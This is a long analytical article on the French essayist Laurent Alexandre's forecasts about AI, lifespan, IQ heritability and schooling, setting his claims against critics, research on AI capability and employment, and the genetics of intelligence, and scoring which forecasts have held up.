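# Laurent Alexandre's claims about AI: the criticism, the dispute with Luc Julia and Alexandre's replies

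## Who Laurent Alexandre is and the argument the critics attack

Laurent Alexandre (born 1960) is a French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist who writes and lectures on artificial intelligence. He argues that AI will soon outdo almost everyone at intellectual work, that people of high ability will gain from this while the rest lose, and that French schools and politicians are unprepared. French geneticists, AI researchers and teachers dispute his forecasts, his use of IQ and his advice on studying. Luc Julia, an engineer known for his work on the voice assistant Siri, holds nearly the opposite view of AI.

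### Career, institute and books

Alexandre trained as a urologist but did not practise surgery for long. According to a profile from around 2018 in the medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, he also earned degrees from Sciences Po, the business school HEC and the ENA, which then trained France's senior civil servants. He later co-founded Doctissimo, a health website modelled on an American site and sold seven years later for 140 million euros. He then bought DNAVision, a company that sequences human genomes, invested in start-ups and wrote a column for the weekly *L'Express*.

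Much of his fame comes from a single video of a French Senate hearing on AI, where he spoke for about twenty minutes on 19 January 2017. Within a month it had 1.25 million views on Facebook, according to L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), which also placed him among the most sought-after speakers in France.

Alexandre also co-founded a think tank, Institut Sapiens. Its *L'Europe à la croisée des chemins* (2018) names Olivier Babeau, Laurent Alexandre and Dominique Calmels as the founders, and gives the institute's purpose as defining the role of humans in a society that digital technology has upended. The same three names appear in Institut Sapiens' *Ce qu'il faut attendre de cette nouvelle* (2019). Babeau, a professor of management at the University of Bordeaux, chairs the institute, so Alexandre is fairly described as its co-founder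 but not its head. Ville de Paris' *L'IA et la sécurité* (2024) records Babeau speaking as the institute's president at a city hearing in March 2024. He asked listeners to take the "intelligence" in AI only in the English sense of information processing, which is much more restrained than Alexandre's usual tone.

Four of Alexandre's books mark out the argument:

- *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death", 2011) is about medical technology pushing back ageing and death.
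- *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017) sets human intelligence, unequal from birth, against machines that keep improving.
- *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying", 2025, with Babeau) tells the young that long university courses no longer prepare them for work.
- *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election", 2026, with a co-author) treats the French election of 2027 as the last opportunity to adapt.

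The first of these belongs to transhumanism, the view that technology should be used to extend human life and raise human abilities. In a talk viewed more than a million times, Alexandre said that people would eventually live a thousand years. The 2017 book is already mostly about AI, which at the time meant systems that recognised images and played Go. An updated version, *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* (2024), covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. By 2026 Alexandre's subject is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

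### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. AI improves very fast.
2. It makes ordinary intellectual work cheap.
3. People with high ability gain from this, and others lose.
4. Schools cannot close the gap.
5. So society must reinvent education, and perhaps enhance the brain.

The best early record of Alexandre's argument is the evidence he gave to the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The office's report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), prints his evidence from the Senate hearing in full and summarises an earlier interview.

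In that interview, on 9 November 2016, Alexandre already put dates on the speed of AI. It would code better and faster than average programmers within fifteen years, he told the rapporteurs, and mediocre human coders would not hold out beyond 2025. At the Senate two months later he added that AI would overtake the best radiologists before 2030, a view he shared with Yann LeCun, who ran one of Facebook's two AI branches. He did not expect everything to move at this pace. Biology and robotics were slow, in his account, and software without a body was fast. The most recent forecast is much bolder. On 10 November 2026 the journalist Jérôme Colombain (2026), in *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, published an interview in which Alexandre expects AI to pass the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027. (A pull quote that circulated with the interview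 has it passing all of them. The answer itself has the "nearly".)

Alexandre then used textbook economics, telling the Senate hearing that AI will be free relative to biological intelligence. When a good is free, he argued, its substitutes, which do the same job, are swept away, while its complements, which are worth more when the good is available, rise in price. Cheap flights, for example, hurt night trains but help hotels at the destination. Alexandre said low-skilled work is a substitute for AI and skilled work is a complement, so microeconomics makes the outcome unavoidable.

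The general principle is sound enough, but it is hard to sort people into the two groups, as Alexandre's own remarks in the same speech show. He said that AI that needs no robot can also replace very skilled work, and that the link between qualifications and the risk of automation had turned out to be far more complex than people imagined ten years earlier. If software can replace a radiologist with a decade of training, qualifications alone do not determine who gains.

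In *La guerre des intelligences*, which came out later that year, intelligence is the deciding factor. The neuroradiologist Luc Picard (2018), in a review also titled *La Guerre des Intelligences*, quotes the book's central line: "intelligence is the mother of all inequalities". Picard also reports its warning that the minimum IQ needed to stay competitive with AI may rise considerably from the 2030s. Alexandre admits that IQ is a rather poor measure and would prefer a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence", but as Picard observes, he still uses IQ for much of his argument.

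Alexandre had already said in his Senate speech that by 2050 everyone who is not complementary to AI will be out of work or in a subsidised job. As an example of the winners, he said WhatsApp's 55 "little geniuses" had created 23 billion dollars of value in four years, twice as much as the 130,000 workers of the carmaker PSA had in a century. But a messaging service owes much of its value to the number of people already on it, so the example is weak evidence of what an extra ten points of IQ will be worth to an accountant. It better supports another claim he made at the hearing, that platforms with huge numbers of users and their data capture most of the gains.

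Alexandre makes two claims about schools. He told the Senate that French schooling was very far behind, unlike schooling in Singapore, Vietnam or Korea, which implies that a better school system could solve the problem. His book makes the stronger claim that school is an obsolete technology because "everything happens before birth", with DNA determining at least half of our intelligence and home and school sharing the smaller part. Geneticists reject that use of heredity. Anyone who accepts it has to give up most of the hope that the first claim places in better schools, since even the best school in Singapore would not help much.

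As a remedy, Alexandre proposed to the senators a fight "day and night" to reform education and vocational training, so that workers at every level of qualification could become complementary to AI. He called a universal basic income "suicidal" because, he argued, it would set aside everyone who cannot keep up and leave them with bread and circuses. In the book he goes further and demands that a "democratisation of biological intelligence" accompany the industrialisation of AI. In one of the book's scenarios, humanity divides into a group with very high IQs and a group that is mentally deficient by comparison, and the state has to create a special welfare benefit for the second group. Alexandre expects the main political quarrel to be between transhumanists and "bioconservatives", and he expects the people he calls the Amish of intelligence to stay a minority.

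A large part of the quarrel is whether Alexandre is predicting all this or recommending it. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he has no doubt that technology will bring about embryo selection, "positive eugenics" (selection for traits people want) and brain enhancement. The newspaper also quotes the geneticist Axel Kahn calling him a "propagandist" who praised transhumanism in print almost every week. Some lines in Alexandre's own book fit neither description very well. In an afterword to his children, he tells them to be as free as they can and to fight their genetic and neurobiological determinisms, which is hard to reconcile with his view that everything happens before birth.

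### What changed between 2011 and 2026

Alexandre's timetable has changed the most. In January 2017 he told the senators that the real issue was "weak" AI, meaning AI that is not conscious of itself. He said fantasies about strong, conscious AI could wait, and cited LeCun for the view that no *Terminator* scenario was conceivable before 2035. In November 2026 he told Colombain that the next French president would govern during the arrival of superintelligence. A presidential term lasts five years, which puts the date at 2032 or earlier. The two forecasts differ slightly in subject, since a superintelligence need not be conscious, but his argument now centres on what he had treated as a distraction.

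Alexandre has also widened the range of workers he considers at risk. In 2017 he argued that AI would eliminate low-skilled work and benefit skilled workers, except radiologists. In 2026 he said it was disrupting every profession, "even the most sophisticated".

In 2017 Alexandre wanted to renovate schools and training, but he now argues for bypassing university. In *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview with de Pape for the Belgian site 21News about the 2025 book, he says universities are sending "our children" to the slaughter. He also says they have admitted young people who were not clever enough or, a new theme for him, not hard-working enough to be there. If he were 18, he says, he would found a start-up at once. As an alternative, the book proposes self-teaching, very short courses and skill in directing several AIs together.

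He has also become warier of AI. In 2016 he warned the rapporteurs that too much regulation could stifle a European AI industry before it could develop, and that requiring algorithms to be traceable would always hold it back. He did not oppose all rules, and two months later he told the Senate that good governance and international regulation would be necessary. Ten years on, he wants to discuss limits on AI itself, such as no self-improvement without control and no decisions without human authorisation. He thinks AI could probably govern better than politicians do, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He would rather replace the people in charge, down to prefects, ambassadors and the heads of education districts, with people who understand the technology.

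Alexandre's complaint that Europe consumes AI made by others has hardly changed. He was already calling France a digital colony of the American and Chinese giants well before ChatGPT.

The shorter timetable in the first step weakens the third, which requires clever people to stay useful alongside the machine. Alexandre had already told the rapporteurs in 2016 that this complementarity would be temporary. If AI overtakes nearly everyone in 2027, a high IQ is an advantage only while people can still contribute to the machine's work, and differences in intelligence should matter less each year. The 2025 book seems to respond by putting more weight on effort. Alexandre told de Pape that today's world is no place for the lazy and that staying competitive with AI takes a lot of work. That may be good advice for the next few years, but it differs from his earlier theory of who will succeed.

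### Who attacks which step

The objections began in the Senate, minutes after the speech. Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, a body that studies employment, doubted that technical progress leads to job losses on a set schedule. She argued that how fast a technology spreads depends on whether it is profitable and on what a society will accept. Supermarkets, she said, had known for years how to automate their checkouts but had not fully done so. She was struck by "so many certainties". Alexandre protested that he had none and had called the future unpredictable. He had called these technologies very unpredictable, but he had also said "100%" about 2050 and "unavoidable" about the economics, so her complaint seems fair.

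Two AI practitioners followed. Jean-Christophe Baillie, a former researcher at Sony's computer science laboratory, said that strong AI would need a genuine theory of intelligence, which might take ten years or a hundred. Jean-Claude Heudin, who directed a school of internet and multimedia studies, thought AI that beats humans at most tasks was very far off, and noted that the most robotised countries had the lowest unemployment. He also understood Alexandre to be saying that France had already lost the battle, and disagreed because he still had hope. Alexandre answered that he had only called it touch and go. Both men spoke almost six years before ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced at a pace closer to Alexandre's expectations than to theirs.

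The later criticism divides roughly by profession. AI researchers and engineers, including Julia, mostly dispute the first step, while people who study employment question how quickly the second follows from it. Geneticists dispute the third and fourth. In April 2018, Kahn and 20 other researchers published a protest in *Le Monde* against Alexandre's statements on the heritability of intelligence. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, within one population under its present conditions. Teachers object to the fourth step and to the advice in the fifth, and opponents of transhumanism object to the idea of enhancing the brain. These criticisms are largely independent of one another, so Kahn's being right about genetics, for example, would not refute the claim that AI will make office work cheap.

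## Alexandre's forecasts on AI, medicine and jobs, and how they have held up

Alexandre has attached dates to his predictions since the early 2010s, and some of those dates have now passed. The table below lists eight predictions. The two about programmers come from his 2016 interview with the parliamentary rapporteurs. The one about unborn children comes from *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), a book in which he argues with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier. The rest come from press interviews. He seldom says what would prove him right, so the tests in the fourth column are based on the plainest reading of his words.

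| Said | Forecast | Due | What would count as true | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, repeated after 2013 | People will live decades longer; 200 years will soon be ordinary and some will reach 1,000 | 2050 for the extra decades, no date for the rest | Life expectancy at least 20 years higher | Not yet due. Nobody has outlived Jeanne Calment, who died at 122 in 1997 |
| 2016 | AI will code better and faster than average programmers | 2031 | AI beats ordinary professionals at most programming tasks | True about five years early, on tasks that researchers can score |
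| 2016 | Mediocre programmers will not hold out | 2025 | Weak programmers can no longer find work | Missed as worded |
| 2016 | Screening an unborn child's whole genome from the mother's blood will become general | Before 2025 | Clinics offer it routinely | Missed |
| 2019 | AI does not threaten medicine but will transform radiology and laboratory biology | None | Doctors keep their profession while the two specialties change | Doctors still practise; "transform" is too vague to score |
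| 2019 | AI cannot beat humans at decisions made with little information | "Coming decades" | Doctors stay ahead when they start from few facts | Wrong, on simulated cases |
| Around the end of 2023 | AI will overtake the human brain | Late 2026 to mid-2029 | He gave no measure | Open |
| November 2026 | AI will pass the intelligence of nearly all humans | 2027 | Depends on "nearly" and on the test | Open |

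On software Alexandre has mostly been right or too cautious. On biology, and on how quickly employers would act, he has been too early.

### Defeating death

A few years after *La mort de la mort*, Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin that he was not a transhumanist, but he stood by the forecast. He said that when we age by a year, we come only nine months closer to death, and that by 2050 we will have gained a few decades. The nine-month figure implies that life expectancy rises by three months a year, or nine years between 2014 and 2050. Gaining even two decades would require more than double that pace, so Alexandre has to explain what would speed it up.

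A study by the research institute IRMES, which Professor Jean-François Toussaint worked on, found a limit to human lifespan. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une étude « absurde », selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, Alexandre compared the study to an 1830 forecast that nobody would ever travel over land faster than a galloping horse. He accepted that there is a limit today, at about 120 years, but expected new technologies to overcome it by editing DNA, regrowing tissue, manufacturing organs and healing cells with "nano-motors".

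Here he lists tools without explaining how any of them would slow the ageing of a whole body, or by how many years. His supporting history is also shaky. He says humanity was stuck at a barrier of 35 years in the Middle Ages, but that was roughly the average lifespan, which the deaths of small children pulled down, while 120 is about the most anyone reaches. He also says that scientists in 1990 did not expect to sequence DNA before 2100, but the Human Genome Project started that year and planned to finish in fifteen years.

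Toussaint replied in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une réfutation non scientifique, selon le Pr Jean-François Toussaint* that Alexandre was a man of letters who had never supported his theses in a peer-reviewed journal. Toussaint also called nanotechnology hot air and said he was still waiting for it to treat a single disease. His complaint about Alexandre's lack of evidence still holds, but he went too far on nanotechnology, since oncologists had been using a drug packed in nanoscale droplets of fat since the 1990s.

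CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* calls Alexandre a "zealous apostle" of transhumanism and describes the death of death as a fantasy. The opinion piece, which recommends a book on transhumanism by Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani, accepts that research on ageing is making real progress, but not enough to extend life that far. It also notes that fifty years of learning about the brain have produced few treatments.

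Alexandre's nearer-term medical forecasts support his critics. In the book with Besnier, he hoped for retinal implants with tens of thousands of pixels before 2025 and expected stem-cell treatment of the human retina to work by about the same year. PRIMA, an implant that let some patients read again in a trial published in 2025, has 378 pixels, and the stem-cell treatments were still in trials. Besnier did not object to curing blindness, but he asked whether we should do everything we are able to do. Alexandre answered that we will go further because we will be able to, which assumes that the ability will come.

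### Medicine and the diagnosis study

In 2019 Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin that medicine would remain a very fine profession and that AI did not threaten it at all. He predicted that AI would "crush" humans in fields with plentiful data, such as radiology and laboratory biology, and that doctors there would move to coordination, management and research. But he said it was "impossible" for AI to overtake the human brain in the coming decades where doctors decide with little information, because AI needs huge amounts of data.

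The second half of that claim has held up badly. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests to get the facts they needed. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

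Alexandre confused two uses of data. A language model needs enormous amounts of text during training, but once trained it can reason about a single patient from a few lines. The study leaves much of medicine untested. The cases were simulated, the physicians were generalists facing cases that might normally go to specialists, and nobody had to examine or treat a patient. It also provides little evidence about his 2017 forecast that AI would overtake the best radiologists before 2030.

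Alexandre has not been consistent about doctors either. In the interview from after 2013, he predicted that within fifteen or twenty years they would have the role of nurses and sign prescriptions that machines had written. Luc Picard's review in the journal *Hegel*, *La Guerre des Intelligences*, reports that the 2017 book forecast the same demotion for 2030, and also the disappearance of orthodontists as cheap transparent aligners arrive from California. Picard called such prospects impressive and "probably exaggerated", and he still looks right about orthodontists. The book's forecast about diagnosis has held up better than Alexandre's later reassurance.

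But in the same 2019 interview, Alexandre said the doctors of 2040 would be "Dr Bovarys" earning twice the minimum wage, though he blamed this on the end of the cap on medical student numbers. He wanted far fewer doctors, about 50,000, all highly trained and well paid, each leading a team of ten.

### All humans, or nearly all

Colombain presented the claim as AI passing "all" humans in 2027, but Alexandre himself said "nearly all", and the difference matters for checking the forecast. "All" comes close to superintelligence, and a single person who still outdoes AI at serious intellectual work would refute it. "Nearly all" is compatible with human experts still leading their fields, because one per cent of humanity is about 80 million people and could include every leading scientist alive.

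By Alexandre's own earlier measure, the weaker version had already come true in 2023. Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* prints a talk of 19 June 2023 in which he gave GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT, an IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people. (He said 20,000 French people were above that, but his percentage implies about 7,500.) Either that score measured intelligence, which leaves nothing to forecast for 2027, or it measured something narrower, and he needs to say what AI will beat people at.

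According to the podcast description *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Alexandre told a dinner debate in January 2025 that human intelligence would be a thousandth of AI's within a decade, and the episode cites an AI gain of one IQ point every 4.5 days. But IQ ranks people against other people, and a score of about 195 would already be rarer than one person in the world's eight billion, so any higher score would be meaningless. At the cited rate, AI would go from 155 to 195 in six months.

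METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a more usable measure, the time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace held to the end of 2027, the horizon would be about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work.

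That is strong support for Alexandre on speed, and it also counts against the charge that his dates are arbitrary. The philosopher Rey (2019) made a general version of that charge in *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, a lecture that names Alexandre only in passing. He argued that people who announce superintelligence cheerfully extend curves of technical progress for decades. They assume that money, energy and raw materials will keep coming, he said, and leave out financial crises, climate change and collapsing ecosystems. None of these had interrupted AI by 2026, though any of them still could. A critic who used the argument to expect little from AI by then would have been badly wrong.

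Alexandre's general reply about dates is that scientists misjudge the speed of technological revolutions. He was more careful in the 2023 talk, where he set out four scenarios: a ceiling just above GPT-4, fast progress that stops short of general AI, general AI that beats humans in every respect, and superintelligence. He gave no probabilities, though he thought general AI was probably only a few years away. Around the end of that year, he said in Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle* that AI would overtake the human brain in "a thousand to two thousand days" at most. That window includes 2027, so on this forecast at least he has kept to his date for about three years.

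METR's figures don't settle the 2027 claim. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and AI does best on software tasks with checkable answers. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a task horizon can't be converted into the share of people a model outperforms.

### The debate with Olivier Rey

Rey debated Alexandre directly after the 2023 talk. The proceedings were published by Patriots for Europe, a political foundation whose members include MEPs from the far-right Rassemblement National. The party's president, Jordan Bardella, closed the conference, and Alexandre told the audience that no French party thought harder about AI. The proceedings are therefore a party-political publication, though they clearly show Rey's disagreement with Alexandre.

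Rey agreed with Alexandre that a country which stays out of AI risks the fate of nineteenth-century China, which European powers with better technology defeated and humiliated. But he worried about what the technology does to the people who use it. He quoted the poet Louis Aragon, who feared that as progress took over our functions one by one, we would also lose the organs that perform them. As evidence, Rey cited the 70% of young Americans unfit for military service, a fall of a quarter in adolescents' physical capacity over forty years, and two decades of declining average IQ in the West. These trends began well before chatbots, so they can't show what AI does to people.

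Alexandre wanted every child to spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4, while Rey wanted to keep children away from AI so that they could use it well later. Alexandre protested that Rey had misunderstood him. He also wanted children to have a broad general culture, arguing that technical knowledge now lasts less than five years on average and that no narrow specialist will withstand AI.

Rey's other objection concerned hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Someone had asked ChatGPT for Fermat's "middle theorem", which does not exist. It replied that a prime number always lies strictly between two consecutive whole numbers, which is impossible. Rey expected GPT-5 to correct this error and then make new ones, so people would still need enough knowledge to judge the answers. That point has held up better than the example itself, which is a dated sign of AI's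 limits in mathematics now that AI solves open problems there. Alexandre told Colombain in 2026 that the hallucination rate "is disappearing", but he gave no figure. If errors become so rare that users stop looking for them, those who can't spot the remaining ones may be worse off.

### Jobs

At the 2023 debate, Alexandre argued that no firm can survive if its managers take three days to do what GPT-5 does in twelve seconds. Rey, who sat on the scientific council of the shipbuilder Naval Group, answered with the example of the submarine yard at Cherbourg, where engineers use AI in clean rooms while boilermakers with sledgehammers finish the curve of the steel plates to the millimetre. His example shows that sophisticated products still need skilled manual workers, but it is less reassuring for people who work at a desk.

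The employment studies of 2026 do not fully match either man's account. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. For France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

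Alexandre's warning that mediocre programmers would not last beyond 2025 was much too strong. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, yet employers have not dismissed office workers on a matching scale. The American and French figures do show harm to people trying to start a career, which also counts against critics who expected no effect on jobs. These studies group people by age and occupation, so they can't test Alexandre's prediction that less intelligent workers will be the ones to lose out.

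### Who gains from the alarm

The section of the CNRS Le Journal piece headed "Marketing of fear and economy of promises" argues that large economic interests are behind transhumanism, and that promises of eternal youth and the end of disease help attract investment. Rey's 2019 lecture similarly argues that a firm can profit from supporting a project that will never succeed, because the wildest promises win a doubtful public over to products with modest benefits.

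Alexandre had such an interest. He was running a DNA-sequencing company when he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that "we are all going to be sequenced". He also sells books and lectures about the upheavals he predicts.

In these exchanges Alexandre questions his critics' motives and doesn't answer the point about money. He claimed to detect a fundamentalist religious outlook behind the IRMES study that treats living longer as a sin. Rey expected Alexandre to treat pessimists similarly, citing a 2017 talk in which Alexandre spoke of old men who can no longer get an erection.

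Genethique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) summarises a debate in which the biologist Jacques Testart argued that most transhumanist promises are vain but will affect society anyway. Alexandre replied that science creates as many problems as it solves and that he did not think anyone could stop it. His reply does not refute Testart's point, since a society can reorganise its schools or embryo clinics around a forecast that never comes true.

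A financial interest is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. Alexandre's statements about AI have often held up, while those about lifespan have much less evidence behind them. A financial interest also wouldn't explain all of his errors. In 2019, he underestimated the threat from AI when he told doctors that it did not threaten their profession and could not beat them when little information was available.

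## IQ, heredity and schooling: Alexandre's claims and the answers of scientists and teachers

Alexandre's prediction that less intelligent people will lose out to AI relies on research into the genetics of intelligence. He gets several findings roughly right, including some that his opponents would rather not discuss. His mistakes are mostly about what those findings mean for schools.

### Money, IQ points and the year 2050

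In *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, an interview for *The Progressive Post*, Alexandre told Bloëdt (2018) that the welfare state can redistribute money but not IQ points. He therefore called managing intellectual inequality the main problem of the 21st century. He said that an excellent furniture mover earns twice as much as a bad one, while an excellent AI specialist can win Facebook a hundred million users, worth tens of billions of dollars. He added that no technology raises people's cognitive abilities, and that letting everyone into university had not made anyone cleverer.

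Alexandre did not conclude that teaching is pointless. He complained that the world had spent very little on research into teaching, compared with what he guessed was about 100 billion dollars on breast cancer research since 1960. He argued that people who deny genetic determinism will never fund the research that could "dynamite" it.

Alexandre was harsher in a 2023 article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire. Citing the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin, he repeated that DNA determines more than half of our intelligence. He attributed 64% of differences in reading ability to genes, leaving "only a third" for family, school, effort and luck. He concluded that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who traced inequality at school to family culture, had cause and effect backwards. Alexandre said middle-class children read well because they inherited good genes, not because their parents own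 books.

Alexandre then quoted Franck Ramus, a cognitive scientist at the École normale supérieure: "On average, the most socially disadvantaged people are also the most genetically disadvantaged." Alexandre concluded that we should break this determinism by 2050 rather than deny it. He expects education to become, from 2040, a branch of medicine that selects embryos and acts on the brain electronically, and he expects this to replace taxes as a way to reduce inequality. He borrowed the phrase "gods and useless" from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, called it atrocious, and said that society must prevent an aristocracy of intelligence.

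Earlier, in February 2018, Alexandre had published a column in *L'Express* titled "Let's encourage gifted women to have more children", according to a bibliography from the engineering school Mines Paris.

### What heritability measures

An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

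Heritability is also about comparisons, and geneticists write it as a ratio:

h² = genetic variance / total variance

Heritability runs from 0, where all the differences come from the environment, to 1, where they are all genetic. De Vienne, in *L'héritabilité, un concept utile souvent dévoyé*, stresses the difference between heritability and heredity. Heredity concerns how genes produce a trait in an individual, while heritability concerns the sources of differences within a population. For example, genes determine the number of fingers on a hand, but most of the differences among adults come from accidents, so the trait's heritability is low.

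Alexandre's claim that DNA determines more than half of our intelligence is wrong as worded, because nobody can divide one person's IQ of 120 into 60 points from genes and 60 from school.

Even if the 50% figure is correct, environment can affect a child's score more than that figure suggests. Suppose each score is the sum of independent genetic and environmental parts. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their total variance is 225. With a heritability of 0.5, the environmental variance is 112.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. A child who moves from an average environment to one that is a standard deviation better would gain about 10.6 points on average, with the same genes. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above would add about 21 points, enough to take a child from 90 to 111.

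The same arithmetic undermines "only a third". If genes account for 64% of the variance in reading, then on a scale where the total standard deviation is 1, the genetic part has a standard deviation of 0.8 and everything else 0.6. Everything else therefore has three quarters as much influence as genes, rather than the half that "only a third" implies.

The example does overstate what schools can do. The environmental part includes illness, luck and test errors, which education policy doesn't control. Researchers who study adult twins in rich countries also tend to find that the home siblings shared explains surprisingly little of the differences in IQ, which supports Alexandre. But they can only study the homes and schools that exist. Height has a heritability of around 0.8, yet the average height of Europeans rose by roughly ten centimetres over a century and a half as food and health improved.

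### Genes and social class

The biologist Richard Lewontin used seeds to illustrate why heritability within a group does not explain a gap between groups. He imagined splitting a bag of mixed seed at random between a bed of rich soil and one of poor soil. Within each bed the plants share the same soil, so the differences in height are entirely genetic and heritability is 1, but the gap between the beds comes entirely from the soil. Similarly, the heritability of IQ among French pupils does not explain why the children of executives outscore the children of labourers.

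But people move up or down in social class partly through success at school, so some average genetic difference between classes can build up over time. Ramus's sentence describes a difference of this kind, and Alexandre did not invent the idea. The Mines Paris bibliography also lists a 2014 paper by Trzaskowski, Plomin and colleagues on genetic influence on family status and children's intelligence.

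Alexandre is wrong to treat genetic differences as proof that family culture hardly matters. Parents pass on only half of their genes to each child. In *The nature of nurture* (2018), Kong and colleagues studied the half that Icelandic children had not inherited, and found that it still predicted how long the children stayed in education. The effect was about 30% as large as that of the genes they had inherited. A gene the child does not carry can't act inside the child, so much of this effect probably comes from what the parents do, which gives Bourdieu some support. Some of it may instead reflect ancestry and who marries whom.

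High heritability isn't evidence that schools are failing either. *Genes and Gini* (Selita and Kovas, 2018) starts from the finding that genetic differences explain more of the variation in life outcomes in some conditions than in others. If France gave every child an equally good school, environmental differences would shrink and the heritability of school results would rise, which Alexandre would presumably read as a defeat for schools.

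Alexandre does not say where the Ramus quotation comes from, and it supports less than he claims because it concerns averages and doesn't give the size of the difference. Ramus's other work fits only part of Alexandre's case. His laboratory, LSCP, lists two 2018 papers that he co-wrote. In one, he and his colleagues asked whether pupils with high IQs are more likely to fail at school and found that they do better than others, as Alexandre would expect. In the other, they looked for what predicts the gap between a pupil's IQ and school results, a gap that would not exist if IQ settled everything. Ramus has also sat since 2018 on the scientific council that advises the French education ministry, which suggests he thinks school can make a difference.

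Other critics object to the politics. Winkel (2023), in *École, QI et inégalités*, attacks the Flemish psychologist Wouter Duyck, who also puts the hereditary share of intelligence at 50%. Duyck concludes that unequal school results are natural and favours sorting children early by ability. Winkel replies that this gives a scientific excuse for a system that already sorts children by social background. Goyer and Borri-Anadon (2017), in *Au-delà des déterminismes biologique et classiste dans l'explication des inégalités scolaires*, discuss a similar charge against *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 American book on IQ and class. An article reposted by Amnesty International criticises biology for repeatedly reviving the idea that people at the top have the "best genes".

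Alexandre's remark about middle-class readers fits that last description closely. The charge of defending the existing order fits him less well, because he calls intellectual inequality explosive and wants to abolish it. Winkel also writes several pages about the racist connections of researchers whom Duyck and a colleague cite. Those connections are a reason to check the research carefully, but they don't show whether a heritability estimate is correct.

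The same genetics can also support redistribution, which Alexandre expects to fade away. According to The Hastings Center's *Will Sociogenomics Reduce Social Inequality?*, the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden hopes that people who understand their luck in the genetic lottery will see that they did not earn their status and will support more redistribution. Her argument works even if nobody's IQ can be raised, since money can still be redistributed. Alexandre would answer that money does not give people influence or an understanding of the world. That is a serious reply, but heritability figures can't settle it, because it is about what people need to live well.

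### What school can change

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an additional year of education raised IQ scores by about one to five points. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which kept whole year groups in school longer regardless of ability. It is unclear whether the gains accumulate with each further year, and the data do not measure the effect of better teaching. Still, the results contradict Alexandre's claim that we have no means of raising cognitive ability.

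*How can we boost IQs of "dull children"?* (Duyme, Dumaret and Tomkiewicz, 1999), a French adoption study, found larger effects. It followed 65 neglected or abused children who had IQs below 86 before they were adopted between the ages of four and six. By early adolescence, those in the poorer adoptive families had gained about 8 points and those in the wealthiest about 19. Very low scores tend to rise on a second test anyway, but that does not easily explain why children in wealthier families gained more. Few children go through such a drastic change of surroundings, so the study gives an idea of how much IQ can rise, but not of how much a school reform would raise it.

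Alexandre bases his claim that schools can't close the gap on a single reform, which halved the size of first-year primary classes in the poorest areas. According to his 2023 article, the share of pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40% to 37% in French and from 40% to 34% in mathematics. The average gains were 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics. He is right that these gains are small for an expensive policy, but the modest effect of one measure doesn't show that every other measure would do as little.

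Comparisons between school systems are also evidence against Alexandre's claims. Winkel reports that social background explained 16.2% of the variance in reading scores in French-speaking Belgium and 17.3% in Flanders, against an average of 11.7% across the rich countries of the OECD. Belgian children do not start out unusually unequal, so he suspects that early sorting widens the gaps. Genetic differences can't easily explain why background matters so much more there than elsewhere.

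Duyck himself says that heredity accounts for only 5% of cognitive ability among poor children, against 50% among the rest. Winkel points out that, if so, school should matter most for poor children, and sorting them early is a bad idea. This argument would also count against Alexandre, but the difference it relies on may not hold everywhere. Tucker-Drob and Bates (2016) reviewed studies from several countries and found such a difference in the United States but not in Western Europe.

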